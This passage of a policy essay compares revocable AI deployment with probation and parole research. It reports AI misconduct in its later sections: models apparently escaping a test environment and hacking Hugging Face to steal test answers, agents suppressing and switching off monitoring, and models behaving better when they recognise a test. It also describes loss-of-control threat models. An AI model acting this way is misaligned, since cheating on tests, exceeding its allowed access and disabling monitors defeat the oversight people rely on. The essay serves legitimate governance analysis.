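The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up only when the milder step has failed, and moves back down when the company complies. The pyramid narrows toward the top because most cases should end at the bottom and very few should reach the top. *Responsive regulation*, a later summary by Braithwaite, emphasizes signalling. A company that can see the severe steps ahead has a reason to solve the problem early.

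A regulator that can threaten to close a business still needs the middle steps, because a company may find a smaller penalty more believable. Suppose a company would save $1 million by ignoring a rule, and closure would cost it $100 million. If the company thinks there is only a 0.5 percent chance that the regulator would close it over this rule, its expected loss is $500,000, so it gains by ignoring the rule. If the regulator would instead fine it $2 million 80 percent of the time, its expected loss is $1.6 million, and the company complies.

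Ayres and Braithwaite gave real examples of this weakness. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it. When the law requires prison for every drunk driver, many police officers don't make the arrest. A government whose only power over an AI company was to ban its main product might have the same problem.

But they did not want to remove the top of the pyramid. They argued that a regulator can be gentle because everyone knows what it could do. A survey of 96 Australian agencies found a group that almost never used its enormous powers, such as closing a broadcaster or stopping production on an oil rig. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns". The survey could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, so it shows that some regulators behave this way but not that the approach works.

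Gentle inspectors may also learn more. Braithwaite watched safety managers at coal mines take friendly inspectors aside and tell them about hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. The inspectors could then use this information to be tough with the company. AI regulators also depend heavily on what developers tell them. In Utah, for example, a company has to report the event that ends its own system's autonomy. A developer that expects to lose its product over any reported breach has a strong reason to report as little as possible.

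Some AI developers want a power of withdrawal along these lines. After the US government made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model over a suspected jailbreak, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that one narrow jailbreak should not trigger a recall, and that recalling every company's models on that basis would essentially stop all new releases. The company still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

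Amodei had described such a power in his essay a few days earlier. A qualified outside tester would evaluate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could act on the results only for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The law would also have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The legislative framework accompanying the essay, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likewise warned against overly broad regulatory power. The limit to four grave dangers resembles what the prosecutors want for parole, which is revocation only for violations that endanger the public.

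Anthropic has an interest in a power that is hard to use against it, but it is also asking for more regulation than US law now imposes. Politicians have taken up part of the idea. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted such a power and a legal duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. But in December, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

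### The sceptical view: recall cannot carry the weight

Sceptics accept that a company can switch off a faulty customer-service agent, but they doubt that recall can protect people from the most dangerous systems. They also worry that governments and companies will take bigger risks because they believe they can always undo a release.

In the simplest case, a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A theft could suddenly put a company-hosted model in the same position. If the developer then withdrew its official version, honest customers would lose access while the thieves kept theirs.

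AI models can also be dangerous before release. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that people inside a company could misuse an unreleased model and that it could leak to adversaries. She also expected that a government check just before launch would face heavy pressure to finish quickly and so might be rushed. She would prefer regular assessments of the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every three months. If she is right, a release scheme whose conditions first apply on launch day starts too late.

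Recall becomes harder as people come to depend on a system. Amodei's June essay mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Staged release is partly an attempt to escape this dilemma by learning while there are few users. But a pilot with 100 patients may be too small to reveal a rare fault. By the time the fault appears among 10 million users, pharmacies may have cut staff and doctors may have stopped keeping appointments free for the patients the system handles. Withdrawal would then hurt people who had done nothing wrong, so an official would hesitate for the same reason a broadcasting regulator hesitates to shut down a television station.

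Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, took this argument furthest. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI systems into complex, high-stakes work, where companies and governments will give them more tools and wider authority to act. Unless people manage this carefully, they think, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control, or could get them without help, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Because even a complete solution to misalignment would not rule out malfunctions, Stix and colleagues consider it highly likely that society would eventually face a threat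 of this kind. Their argument is theoretical and gives no numerical estimate of the risk.

They also sorted loss-of-control events by how much damage they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, but containment is still possible. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. These categories suggest that revocable release suits deviations well, because someone can notice the problem and roll the system back. It helps with bounded events only if the order to withdraw the system comes early and people obey it. It can't help after a strict loss of control, because there would be no later stage in which to apply the lessons. A supporter of strict conditions would reply that this is why withdrawal must come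 at the first breach. A sceptic would answer that the first visible breach may already be the catastrophe.

Sceptics also distrust promises that companies can rewrite. By December 2025, 12 companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting release in nine of the policies and conditions for halting development in eight. All 12 allowed for later revision. The count does not show whether companies would follow their policies under pressure. Anthropic, one of the eight, loosened its commitment to pause two months later.

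AI companies can revise their own release conditions, whereas parolees cannot rewrite the conditions of their parole. Revision can be reasonable, because developers learn more about the risks and a threshold that looked sensible in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But an outsider often cannot tell whether a company changed a condition because of better evidence or because a competitor was catching up.

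Amodei has himself become a critic of relying on voluntary measures and disclosure. Anthropic spent 2025 supporting transparency laws such as California's SB 53, on the reasoning that nobody yet knew enough to write good binding rules. By June 2026 he thought the risks had become clear enough to require binding regulation. In November he listed five elements for a law:

- required risk assessments
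- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement
- a controlled pace for the most advanced AI development

Amodei still wants the government to be able to reverse a release. But most of this list would affect what companies do before release, which suggests he does not expect withdrawal to be enough.

The sceptics' last doubt is about the evidence each stage depends on. A model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Even a system that can't do this may look safe at an early stage because it had no chance to do harm. Stix and colleagues separate three things people control about an AI system: the setting it works in, the tools and opportunities it has, and what it is permitted to do with them. Staged release changes all three as it proceeds. An agent that has drafted emails for six months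 without trouble has shown very little about what it would do with access to a bank account. Similarly, a parole board learns only a limited amount from the sobriety of a prisoner who could not easily get alcohol.

Stix and colleagues would put more effort into limiting what a system could do if it went wrong. They would give it only the permissions its task needs and, before connecting a new tool, think through every action the tool would make possible, including harmful ones. They also call for constant monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to carry out. A defender of staged release could fairly answer that a limit on permissions is a deployment condition, so the two sides are closer than they sound. They differ over what should happen when nobody notices a breach in time, because the sceptics want the system to be unable to do very much even then.

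### Five questions that divide them

Supporters of all three views would test AI systems before release and keep some power to withdraw them. Much of their disagreement is about five questions of fact.

1. **Do breaches predict harm?** The strict view relies on this most heavily. If late logs and missed reviews are no more common before accidents than at other times, withdrawing a system over them mostly produces false alarms. The answer may differ from one condition to another, and a refused inspection could matter much more than a late form.

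2. **Does closer watching help?** Supporters of strict conditions expect monitoring to prevent harm, either because people behave better under observation or because somebody steps in earlier. Petersilia and Turner's results suggest that it may mainly uncover more technical violations. For an AI system the effect could be different, since an engineer who finds a fault can sometimes repair it for every user at once.

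3. **Do small sanctions work?** Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid makes sense only if persuasion and warnings settle most cases. Otherwise a regulator wastes months on the lower steps while the danger continues. An AI model also has no reason to dread a warning letter, so any effect would have to come through the company that runs it.

4. **Is withdrawal possible?** Both the strict and the graduated approaches need a severe final step that people believe in. The sceptics' case becomes much weaker if governments and companies can remove a widely used model quickly and at a bearable cost, and much stronger if customers, thieves or competitors can keep it going.

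5. **Is early conduct informative?** Every form of staged release assumes that good results with a few users and narrow powers justify adding more. If a system's behaviour changes when it gains new powers, or when it no longer seems to be in a test, then passing one stage says little about the next, however well the developer kept its conditions.

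## Does a broken condition predict harm?

Doctors judge a diagnostic test by comparing its results with the illnesses that patients turn out to have. The same method works for a broken condition, with harm in place of illness. Three figures describe how well the test does:

- Accuracy is the share of flagged cases that would have gone on to cause harm.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the test flags.
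- The missed-harm rate is the share of harmful cases that the test does not flag.

The accuracy of a flag also depends on how common harm is. Suppose a test flags 90 percent of harmful cases and 10 percent of harmless ones. If a third of all cases are harmful, about 82 percent of the flagged cases will be harmful. If one case in 100 is harmful, the figure drops to about 8 percent, because false alarms far outnumber real ones. When an AI failure is serious but rare, even a good warning sign will mostly flag systems that would have caused no harm.

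It is hard to measure whether a breach predicts harm. Once a judge imprisons someone for breaking a condition, nobody can see whether that person would have committed a crime if left free. Withdrawing an AI system creates the same problem. A researcher needs a place where the authorities stopped imprisoning people for one type of breach, and a way to see what those people did next.

### North Carolina's 2011 reform

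On 1 December 2011, North Carolina's Justice Reinvestment Act limited judges' power to revoke probation. Previously, they could revoke it for any technical violation, including unpaid fees, missed meetings and failed drug tests. Under the act, they could generally revoke it only for a new crime or for absconding (fleeing supervision). For other violations, they could impose a shorter confinement of 90 days in state prison for people on probation for a felony, or up to 90 days in jail for a misdemeanour. They could still revoke the probation of someone who had already served two of these confinements, but few probation terms lasted long enough for that.

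In *Who Gets a Second Chance?* (2021), the economist Evan Rose used records of about 546,000 probation terms to compare people who started probation before and after the change. Arrests might have risen or fallen without the reform, so he used people on unsupervised probation as a control group. The reform hardly affected them, because they have no officer to enforce the rules and judges revoked fewer than 1 percent of them for technical violations in the first year. Arrest rates in the two groups had moved together for more than three years before the reform.

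Before the reform, judges revoked the probation of 15 percent of supervised probationers for technical violations within a year, and police arrested 29 percent. After it, technical revocations fell by 5.3 percentage points relative to the control group, and arrests increased by 2.0 points. Rose attributed the whole increase in arrests to the people whom judges no longer sent to prison. On that assumption, police arrested about 37 percent of those people within the year.

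The table below applies Rose's estimates to 1,000 probationers. It leaves out people who would have had their probation revoked under either set of rules, such as those who fled.

| | New arrest within a year | No arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules would have meant revocation | 22 | 37 | 59 |
| Old rules would have left them at home | 317 | 624 | 941 |
| Total | 339 | 661 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 22 out of 59, or 37 percent. The false-alarm rate is 37 out of 661, or about 6 percent, and the missed-harm rate is 317 out of 339, or about 94 percent.

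The false-alarm rate was only 6 percent mainly because judges revoked few people of any sort. The old rules caught about 6.4 percent of the people who would have had a new arrest and 5.6 percent of those who would not. Picking names at random would have caught the same share of both groups, so the rules did only slightly better than chance.

Rose rates the rules more favourably. He puts their accuracy roughly 10 points above the average arrest rate, but he uses the 29 percent average from before the reform, when prison removed some people before police could arrest them. The fair comparison in the table is with 34 percent. However, 37 percent over part of a year is a stronger sign of risk than 34 percent over a whole one, because someone whom a judge would have revoked in the eighth month has only four months left in which to be arrested.

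Timing also explains some of the missed harms. The riskiest probationers tend to reoffend early, but the risk of technical revocation peaks about halfway through the first year. By the time judges were revoking most often, police had already arrested many of the people the rules were supposed to catch. A warning sign for an AI system would have the same weakness if it usually appeared after the harm.

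### How far to trust the estimate

Rose's calculation assumes that milder penalties did not change how people behaved. If probationers had committed more crimes because they no longer feared prison for breaking rules, some of the extra arrests would have come from people whose probation judges would never have revoked. He found no rise in rule-breaking after the reform, and almost no change in the underlying risk of arrest. This agrees with trials of closer supervision, including Petersilia and Turner's 14-site trial, which found more violations but no fewer arrests.

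The short confinements also complicate the result, because a person in jail for 90 days has less time to be arrested. The 37 percent therefore reflects what people did under the milder penalty, and it might have been higher with no penalty at all. Rose's *Online Appendix for "Who Gets a Second Chance?"* cites interviews in which officials said they used the confinements where they would once have revoked. The state dropped the confinements for misdemeanours in 2015, and the main patterns stayed the same.

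An arrest is also only a rough measure of harm. Police miss many crimes, and some of the people they arrest are innocent. The most common new offence in the North Carolina data was a minor misdemeanour. Rose estimated that for every $100 the state spent on revocation, it saved only about $35 on imprisoning people for new arrests. To break even, the crime prevented would have to be worth the other $65 to society, and existing estimates of the cost of crime were too imprecise for him to say whether it was.

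### Who the rules caught, and which rules

The rules were much less accurate for black probationers than for everyone else.

| | Nonblack probationers | Black probationers |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in technical revocations | 3.6 points | 7.4 points |
| Rise in arrests | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Accuracy | 56 percent | 31 percent |
| False-alarm rate | 2.5 percent | 9.1 percent |
| Missed-harm rate | 93 percent | 93 percent |

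Before the reform, police arrested about 31 percent of all black probationers in their first year of probation. Black probationers whom the old rules would have sent to prison were therefore no more likely to be arrested than black probationers on average. The reform removed almost all of the racial gap in technical revocations but hardly changed the gap in arrests.

Rose found little sign that individual officers or judges caused the difference. For the same violation, officers recommended revocation equally often for black and nonblack probationers, and judges agreed equally often. The gap was about as large for drug tests, which a computer system schedules, as for missed meetings, which an officer could overlook. Black probationers broke the rules more often, and Rose suggests that some had less money for fees or poorer access to transport. He could not rule out a bias that all officers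 shared.

Federal figures do not show the same pattern. Cohen and Starr (2022), analysts for the federal courts, counted revocations among cases that closed in 2021. Their percentages imply that judges revoked supervision for technical violations in about 15 percent of black people's cases and 18 percent of white people's. These raw counts do not show what anyone would have done if left alone, but they suggest that the racial gap in North Carolina depended on which rules the state enforced and how.

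Violations of the fee rules were the worst predictors of harm. North Carolina charged people for supervision and court costs, and about half of all probation terms included a violation for not paying. The reform changed the penalties for many rules at once, so Rose could not isolate the effect of each rule by comparing outcomes before and after. He instead built a statistical model of when people broke each type of rule and when police arrested them, and used it to simulate what would happen if judges revoked probation for some types of violation and ignored others.

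Enforcing the fee rules almost always made the results worse, especially for black men. If judges had enforced the drug rules instead of the fee rules, the state would have caught 2 to 3 percentage points more of the black probationers who went on to reoffend, and imprisoned 12 points fewer of those who did not. Fee violations also tend to build up late in a probation term, after police have already arrested many of the riskiest people. Even apart from this timing, black men who could not pay were less likely to reoffend than those who could.

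Drug rules and reporting rules did better, and about equally well. Enforcing both caught more future offenders, but also more people who would not have offended. But the reporting category combined missed meetings with absconding, so the results don't show how well a single missed meeting predicts offending.

### What came before revocation

The City Journal researchers, who think many technical violators are committing crimes, looked at parolees instead. Pennsylvania sent 9,517 parolees back to prison between January 2024 and October 2025, 5,596 of them for technical violations. Police had recently arrested 1,047 of those 5,596 (18.7 percent) for a new offence. More than a tenth of these arrests were for violent crimes, so about 2 percent of the parolees returned for technical violations had a new arrest for violence.

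The share rose to more than a third when the researchers added people whose violation itself suggested a crime, such as a failed drug test, and to nearly half when they also added absconders. The remaining technical returns, a little over half, involved no new arrest, apparent offence or absconding.

The researchers cited a federal study, U.S. Courts' *Just the Facts* (2022), and its text largely supports them. Of the federal cases that judges revoked for technical reasons in 2021, about 34 percent also had new criminal activity on record. Excluding those cases lowers the technical share of all revocations from 66 percent to 43 percent. Cases that ended in revocation averaged ten violations, compared with six in other cases with violations.

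City Journal also quoted the study's conclusion that technical revocations had "relatively negligible impacts on federal prison populations". The study reached that conclusion mainly because nearly 60 percent of people revoked only for technical violations received sentences of six months or less, which they usually served in local jails. The conclusion does not support the idea that the violations concealed crimes.

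Neither study can show whether a violation predicts crime, because neither has comparable figures for people who kept the rules. Among returned technical violators, 18.7 percent had a new arrest, but without that comparison we can't tell whether the rate is high, low or ordinary. In North Carolina, police arrested 29 percent of probationers within a year of starting probation, though the two populations differ.

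### Whether the two bodies of work conflict

City Journal examined what people had done before their revocation, whereas Rose estimated what they would have done next. They also counted different people, because Rose called a revocation technical only if police had made no arrest first. The 1,047 Pennsylvania parolees with new arrests would have counted in his data as arrests.

Both findings could hold at once. Suppose Pennsylvania sends 1,000 parolees back for technical violations, and 187 of them already have a new arrest. If Rose's 37 percent applied to the other 813, about 300 would have been arrested within the year if they had stayed free, and about 510 would not. Nearly half of the group would then have had a new arrest or been heading for one, and slightly more than half would not have needed to be in prison.

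The 37 percent may not carry over, however. Pennsylvania's parolees had all served time, while the typical North Carolina probationer had no earlier sentence to prison or supervision. The Pennsylvania figures also include absconders. North Carolina's judges could still revoke probation for absconding after the reform, so the before-and-after comparison doesn't cover it. The two sides may not disagree much about absconders, since even the legislature that ended prison for unpaid fees kept it for people who fled.

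City Journal counts a failed drug test as an apparent crime, while Rose counts it as a broken rule and asks whether an arrest followed. If drug use is itself the harm, the test detects it directly. If the harm is theft or violence, a failed test is only a fairly weak warning sign. Anyone who sets conditions for an AI system first has to decide whether a violation such as "the agent used a tool it was not authorised to use" is itself the harm or a sign of worse to come.

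### Process breaches by AI developers

Nobody has figures like Rose's for AI systems, although developers do break or bend process rules. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of abilities and safety tests, weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a comparable report, saying it was not a frontier model.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the more serious accusation that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by departing from its own safety framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the High risk level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework called for safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project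 said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its internal safety group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, though the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on stand-in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) advertised that the model could take on "long-running tasks", but a model can work on a long task with a person steering it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the rule did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

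In July, OpenAI disclosed that two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They used a previously unknown software flaw and were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that this settled the argument about long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

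The sequence offers some evidence that a breach can predict harm, because the disputed safeguard concerned models acting against their developers' wishes, which is what happened in July. An unpaid fee has no such connection to burglary. But the February and July models were different, and the attack came from a test, not from a product in customers' hands. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it experiments with its models. If so, adding the missing safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex in February might not have stopped the July attack. No court or regulator has publicly decided whether OpenAI broke the rule.

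Even if those doubts were resolved, the case would fill only one cell of the two-by-two table, a breach followed by harm. It cannot show how often developers break such a rule without harm following, and people choose such cases because of how they end. Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster had the same limit.

The July attack, in which an AI system broke into another company's computers, also counts, in a sense, as a missed harm. State officials said it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

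Vague rules make all this harder to measure, because researchers cannot count breaches if people disagree about what a breach is. Several experts told Nolan that the July models seemed to have reached the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Johnston pointed out that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", so OpenAI could argue that the ones its models exploited were not severe enough. When asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, OpenAI said only that it was conducting a thorough review.

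### What data would answer the question

Filling in the table for AI would require a register of every breach of a deployment condition, including trivial ones that a company fixes in an afternoon. The register would need to give dates, because a breach that comes after the harm can't predict it, and to cover similar systems whose developers kept the conditions.

The record of harm should come from outside the developer, for example from customers, security firms or auditors. Otherwise the companies that hide the most harm would appear safest, and failing to report an incident would look harmless because the incident would be missing from the record.

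The small number of cases is a serious obstacle. Suppose 5 percent of releases normally lead to a serious incident, and the risk doubles to 10 percent when the developer has broken a process rule. A study would need about 430 releases with a violation and 430 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and the largest developers do not release that many advanced models in a year. Researchers could get answers sooner from cheaper systems, such as the thousands of customer-service agents that businesses run. They would learn how well a late log predicts a data leak, but probably not how well it predicts a catastrophe.

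A regulator could also set up the kind of comparison that arose by accident in North Carolina. If it stopped suspending systems for one type of minor breach on a set date and kept its other rules the same, researchers could compare what happened before and after. It might randomly assign minor breaches to a warning or a rollback, provided that the possible harm was small.

### When a breach blinds the overseer

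A missing report can make a failure worse even if it neither predicts the failure nor makes it more likely. If the retailer's customer-service agent from the earlier example starts leaking ten home addresses a day, reviewers who read a log every Monday will stop it within a week, after 70 addresses at most. If three logs in a row go missing, the leak can run for four weeks and expose 280.

A late report may also be a sign of concealment. Suppose one developer in 100 is hiding a serious incident, and that those developers file late 60 percent of the time, while the others file late 5 percent of the time. A late report then raises the chance that a developer is hiding an incident from 1 percent to about 11 percent, but about eight in nine late reports would still come from developers who aren't hiding one. These numbers are invented, and with the true ones a late report could be a much better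 or worse predictor.

In the July case, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, and California alleges that it had ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks. The company could not have reported on time an attack it had not noticed. Officials knew even less. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which state attorneys general sent in August, bases its account on "public reporting".

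California sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations and says the company's lack of transparency has left the true extent of its violations unknown. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims yet.

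The Associated Press also reported OpenAI's disclosure in October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A late form usually reflects on the people who run a system, but an agent disabling its own monitoring is closer to someone cutting off an ankle tag, and the breach is evidence about the agent itself. It would be reasonable to treat this as a serious warning even if no harm was found, because the people in charge could no longer be sure that none had occurred.

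How strongly to respond to a given chance of harm depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, but an overseer can investigate a late report before deciding whether to ignore it or withdraw the system. Doctors usually follow a positive screening test with a more precise one, and a regulator could similarly send an inspector. If the inspector finds 90 percent of hidden incidents and wrongly suspects 5 percent of innocent developers, a bad inspection after a late report raises the chance of concealment from 11 percent to nearly 70. A developer that refuses the inspection prevents this second test, which is a good reason to treat refusal more severely than lateness, as US federal law does with refused drug tests.

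## Do more conditions and closer watching prevent harm?

Adding conditions or checking more often may catch more harm, but it also produces more violations and false alarms. We can calculate how fast violations and false alarms build up, but only experiments can show whether harm falls too.

### How conditions add up

Suppose someone has *n* conditions and breaks each one with probability *p* in any month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ in a month and 1 − (1 − *p*)¹²ⁿ over a year.

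With 20 conditions and a 1 percent monthly chance of breaking each, the chance of breaking at least one is 18 percent a month and 91 percent a year, as mentioned earlier. Cutting the list to five lowers the yearly figure only to 45 percent, so even with a short list, nearly half of a very reliable group will break a condition within a year.

In practice, violations often happen together. A probationer who loses a job may miss a fee payment, break the work rule and move house without permission in the same month. The table shows the chance of at least one violation in a year under three assumptions, each with an average monthly risk of 1 percent per condition.

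| Conditions | All independent | One person in ten is much less reliable | All conditions always broken together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 33% | 11% |
| 10 | 70% | 51% | 11% |
| 20 | 91% | 73% | 11% |

In the middle column, 90 percent of people break each condition in 0.5 percent of months, and the other 10 percent do so in 5.5 percent. Correlation lowers the share of people with any violation but not the average number, which is 2.4 a year with 20 conditions in every column. With 20 conditions, the unreliable 10 percent average about 13 violations a year and everyone else about one. The number of violations therefore separates the two groups well, but having any violation does not, since 70 percent of the reliable people also have at least one.

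An AI system can break several conditions for one reason. If a server crashes overnight, the retailer's customer-service agent might miss its log deadline, its response-time target and its monitoring requirement. If a reviewer counts that one fault as three violations, and sanctions grow with the count, the agent could go from a note in the file to a rollback by morning.

Repeating a check raises the chance of a false alarm in the same way. A monthly test that wrongly flags a sound system 5 percent of the time has a 46 percent chance of flagging it at least once in a year, assuming the errors are independent from month to month. If the test wrongly flags a permanent feature of the system, such as medical vocabulary that resembles a request for poison, the system may fail every month, and repeating the test will not expose the mistake.

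### The 14-site trial

Petersilia and Turner's largest trial of close supervision ran from 1986 to 1991 in nine US states. It covered about 2,000 adults, most of them men with long criminal records, and excluded anyone whose current conviction was for a violent crime. Each of the 14 sites designed its own programme. Researchers at RAND then randomly assigned eligible people to the programme or to a control group, which at most sites received ordinary probation or parole.

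Officers met people in the programmes face to face 5.8 times a month on average, compared with 1.6 times for the controls, and drug-tested them 1.4 times a month, compared with 0.2. They also enforced the rules more strictly.

The published averages are not quite a fair comparison, because the close-supervision figures cover all 14 sites but the control figures cover only the eight where the alternative was routine supervision. The last two columns below give simple averages for both groups across those eight sites.

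| Within one year | Close supervision, 14 sites | Controls, 8 sites | Close supervision, same 8 sites | Controls, same 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any technical violation | 65% | 38% | 61% | 43% |
| Any arrest | 37% | 33% | 36% | 29% |
| Return to prison | 24% | 15% | 21% | 15% |

On either comparison, close supervision produced many more violations and more returns to prison, with no fall in arrests.

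A programme in Houston was meant to supervise high-risk parolees closely in the community. Officers found technical violations by 81 percent of them and by 33 percent of a control group on ordinary parole. Arrest rates were similar, at 44 and 40 percent, but 21 percent of the closely supervised group went back to prison for technical violations, compared with 4 percent of the controls. At the end of the year, about 30 percent of the closely supervised group and 18 percent of the controls were in prison.

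Ventura County, California, is the main exception. Police there arrested 32 percent of the closely supervised group and 53 percent of the controls, a statistically significant difference. Ventura also had the most intensive supervision of the California sites, so supervision may work only above some threshold. Petersilia and Turner noted that officers at the average site spent less than two hours a month with each person, and that tougher programmes might do better. But even if close supervision had no effect anywhere, a trial with 14 sites would have about an even chance of finding at least one significant difference. In Macon, Georgia, officers met people 16 times a month and police arrested 42 percent of them. In Seattle, officers met people 3.4 times a month and police arrested 46 percent.

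The 12 programmes that added supervision to ordinary probation or parole cost an average of $7,200 per person for the year, compared with $4,700 for the controls. Much of the extra money went on imprisoning people for violations.

### Detecting more crime, or preventing less

An arrest depends on somebody noticing the crime, so close supervision could reduce crime without reducing arrests. Suppose a group under ordinary supervision commits 100 crimes and police make arrests for 30 of them. Under close supervision the group commits 80, but police make arrests for 40 percent of those, or 32. Petersilia and Turner gave this warning about their own results, and people they interviewed in Contra Costa County thought that close supervision made them more likely to be caught breaking rules, especially rules about drugs.

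Increased detection almost certainly explains much of the rise in technical violations. Someone who would test positive for drugs on one day in ten has a 19 to 27 percent chance of at least one positive result if tested two or three times a year. With 17 tests a year, roughly the average under close supervision, the chance rises to 83 percent, even though the person's drug use is the same.

Catching these extra violations might still be worthwhile if they were early signs of crime. Petersilia and Turner found few significant relationships between the number of violations and the number of arrests for people in the California and Texas programmes. Souryal (1996), in *Violations of Probation Release Conditions and Criminal Recidivism*, reanalysed about 1,000 cases from ten of the sites, adjusting for criminal history, the intensity of supervision and the chance that a person was locked up and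 so could not be arrested. For the most part, people charged with technical violations were less likely to be arrested than people who were not.

Souryal suggested two explanations. People who break supervision rules may be different from people who commit crimes, or being charged with a violation may frighten people into behaving better. The second explanation would support strict enforcement. But if it were right, arrests should have been lower under close supervision, where officers charged far more violations. They were not, although better detection could have hidden an improvement.

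### Fewer visits and more visits in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's probation department tested both lighter and closer supervision. In 2007 it wanted to know whether it could safely spend less time on people at low risk. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built a statistical model from more than 30,000 past cases and used it to pick out people unlikely to be charged with murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sex crime within two years. *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders* (Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,559 of these people, 800 to lighter supervision and 759 to the usual kind.

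Two officers took over the group under lighter supervision, with an average of 323 active clients each, compared with 135 for the other officers. The policy for this group was one office visit every six months instead of one a month, but officers had never kept to the monthly schedule. In practice, the lighter group averaged 2.4 visits a year and the other group 4.5.

| Within one year | Lighter supervision | Usual supervision |
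|---|---|---|
| Any new criminal charge | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Charge for a serious offence | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Time in the local jail | 15.0% | 16.5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The trial was large enough to rule out a big increase in crime, but not a small one. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the share of people charged under lighter supervision could plausibly have been anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower to about 5 points higher.

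The trial had other limits. Court records covered only Philadelphia. About 18 percent of the lighter group proved ineligible and went back to ordinary supervision, and only 36 percent stayed with the two officers for the whole year, partly because many people's sentences ended. The result is also weak evidence about the effects of a larger cut, such as from 12 visits a year to two.

Barnes and colleagues also compared their two groups on 39 characteristics, such as age and criminal record, to see whether random assignment had worked. Only chance had separated the groups, so any significant difference was a false alarm. They found two, almost exactly the 5 percent to be expected. An auditor who ran 39 tests on a sound AI system would probably get a couple of false alarms too.

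In 2010 the department began the opposite experiment with 832 men its model rated high-risk. It put 447 under intensive supervision, with at least twice the usual contact, and 385 under ordinary supervision. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to evaluated programmes, neither the men nor their officers knew they were in a trial.

Hyatt and Barnes (2015), in *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime*, reported that prosecutors charged 40.5 percent of the intensive group with a new offence within a year and 41.6 percent of the others. The result was the same for violent, property and drug crime. They had thought that close supervision might at least reveal crimes sooner, but the time to first arrest was nearly identical. This counts against the idea that better detection hid a fall in crime, because the two effects would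 have had to cancel almost exactly, month by month.

Intensive supervision did change other outcomes. Men under it were 11.2 percentage points more likely than men in the ordinary group to stop reporting for so long that a warrant went out for their arrest, and 12.3 points more likely to spend time in jail. If more checks drive some people away, an overseer can end up knowing less about them.

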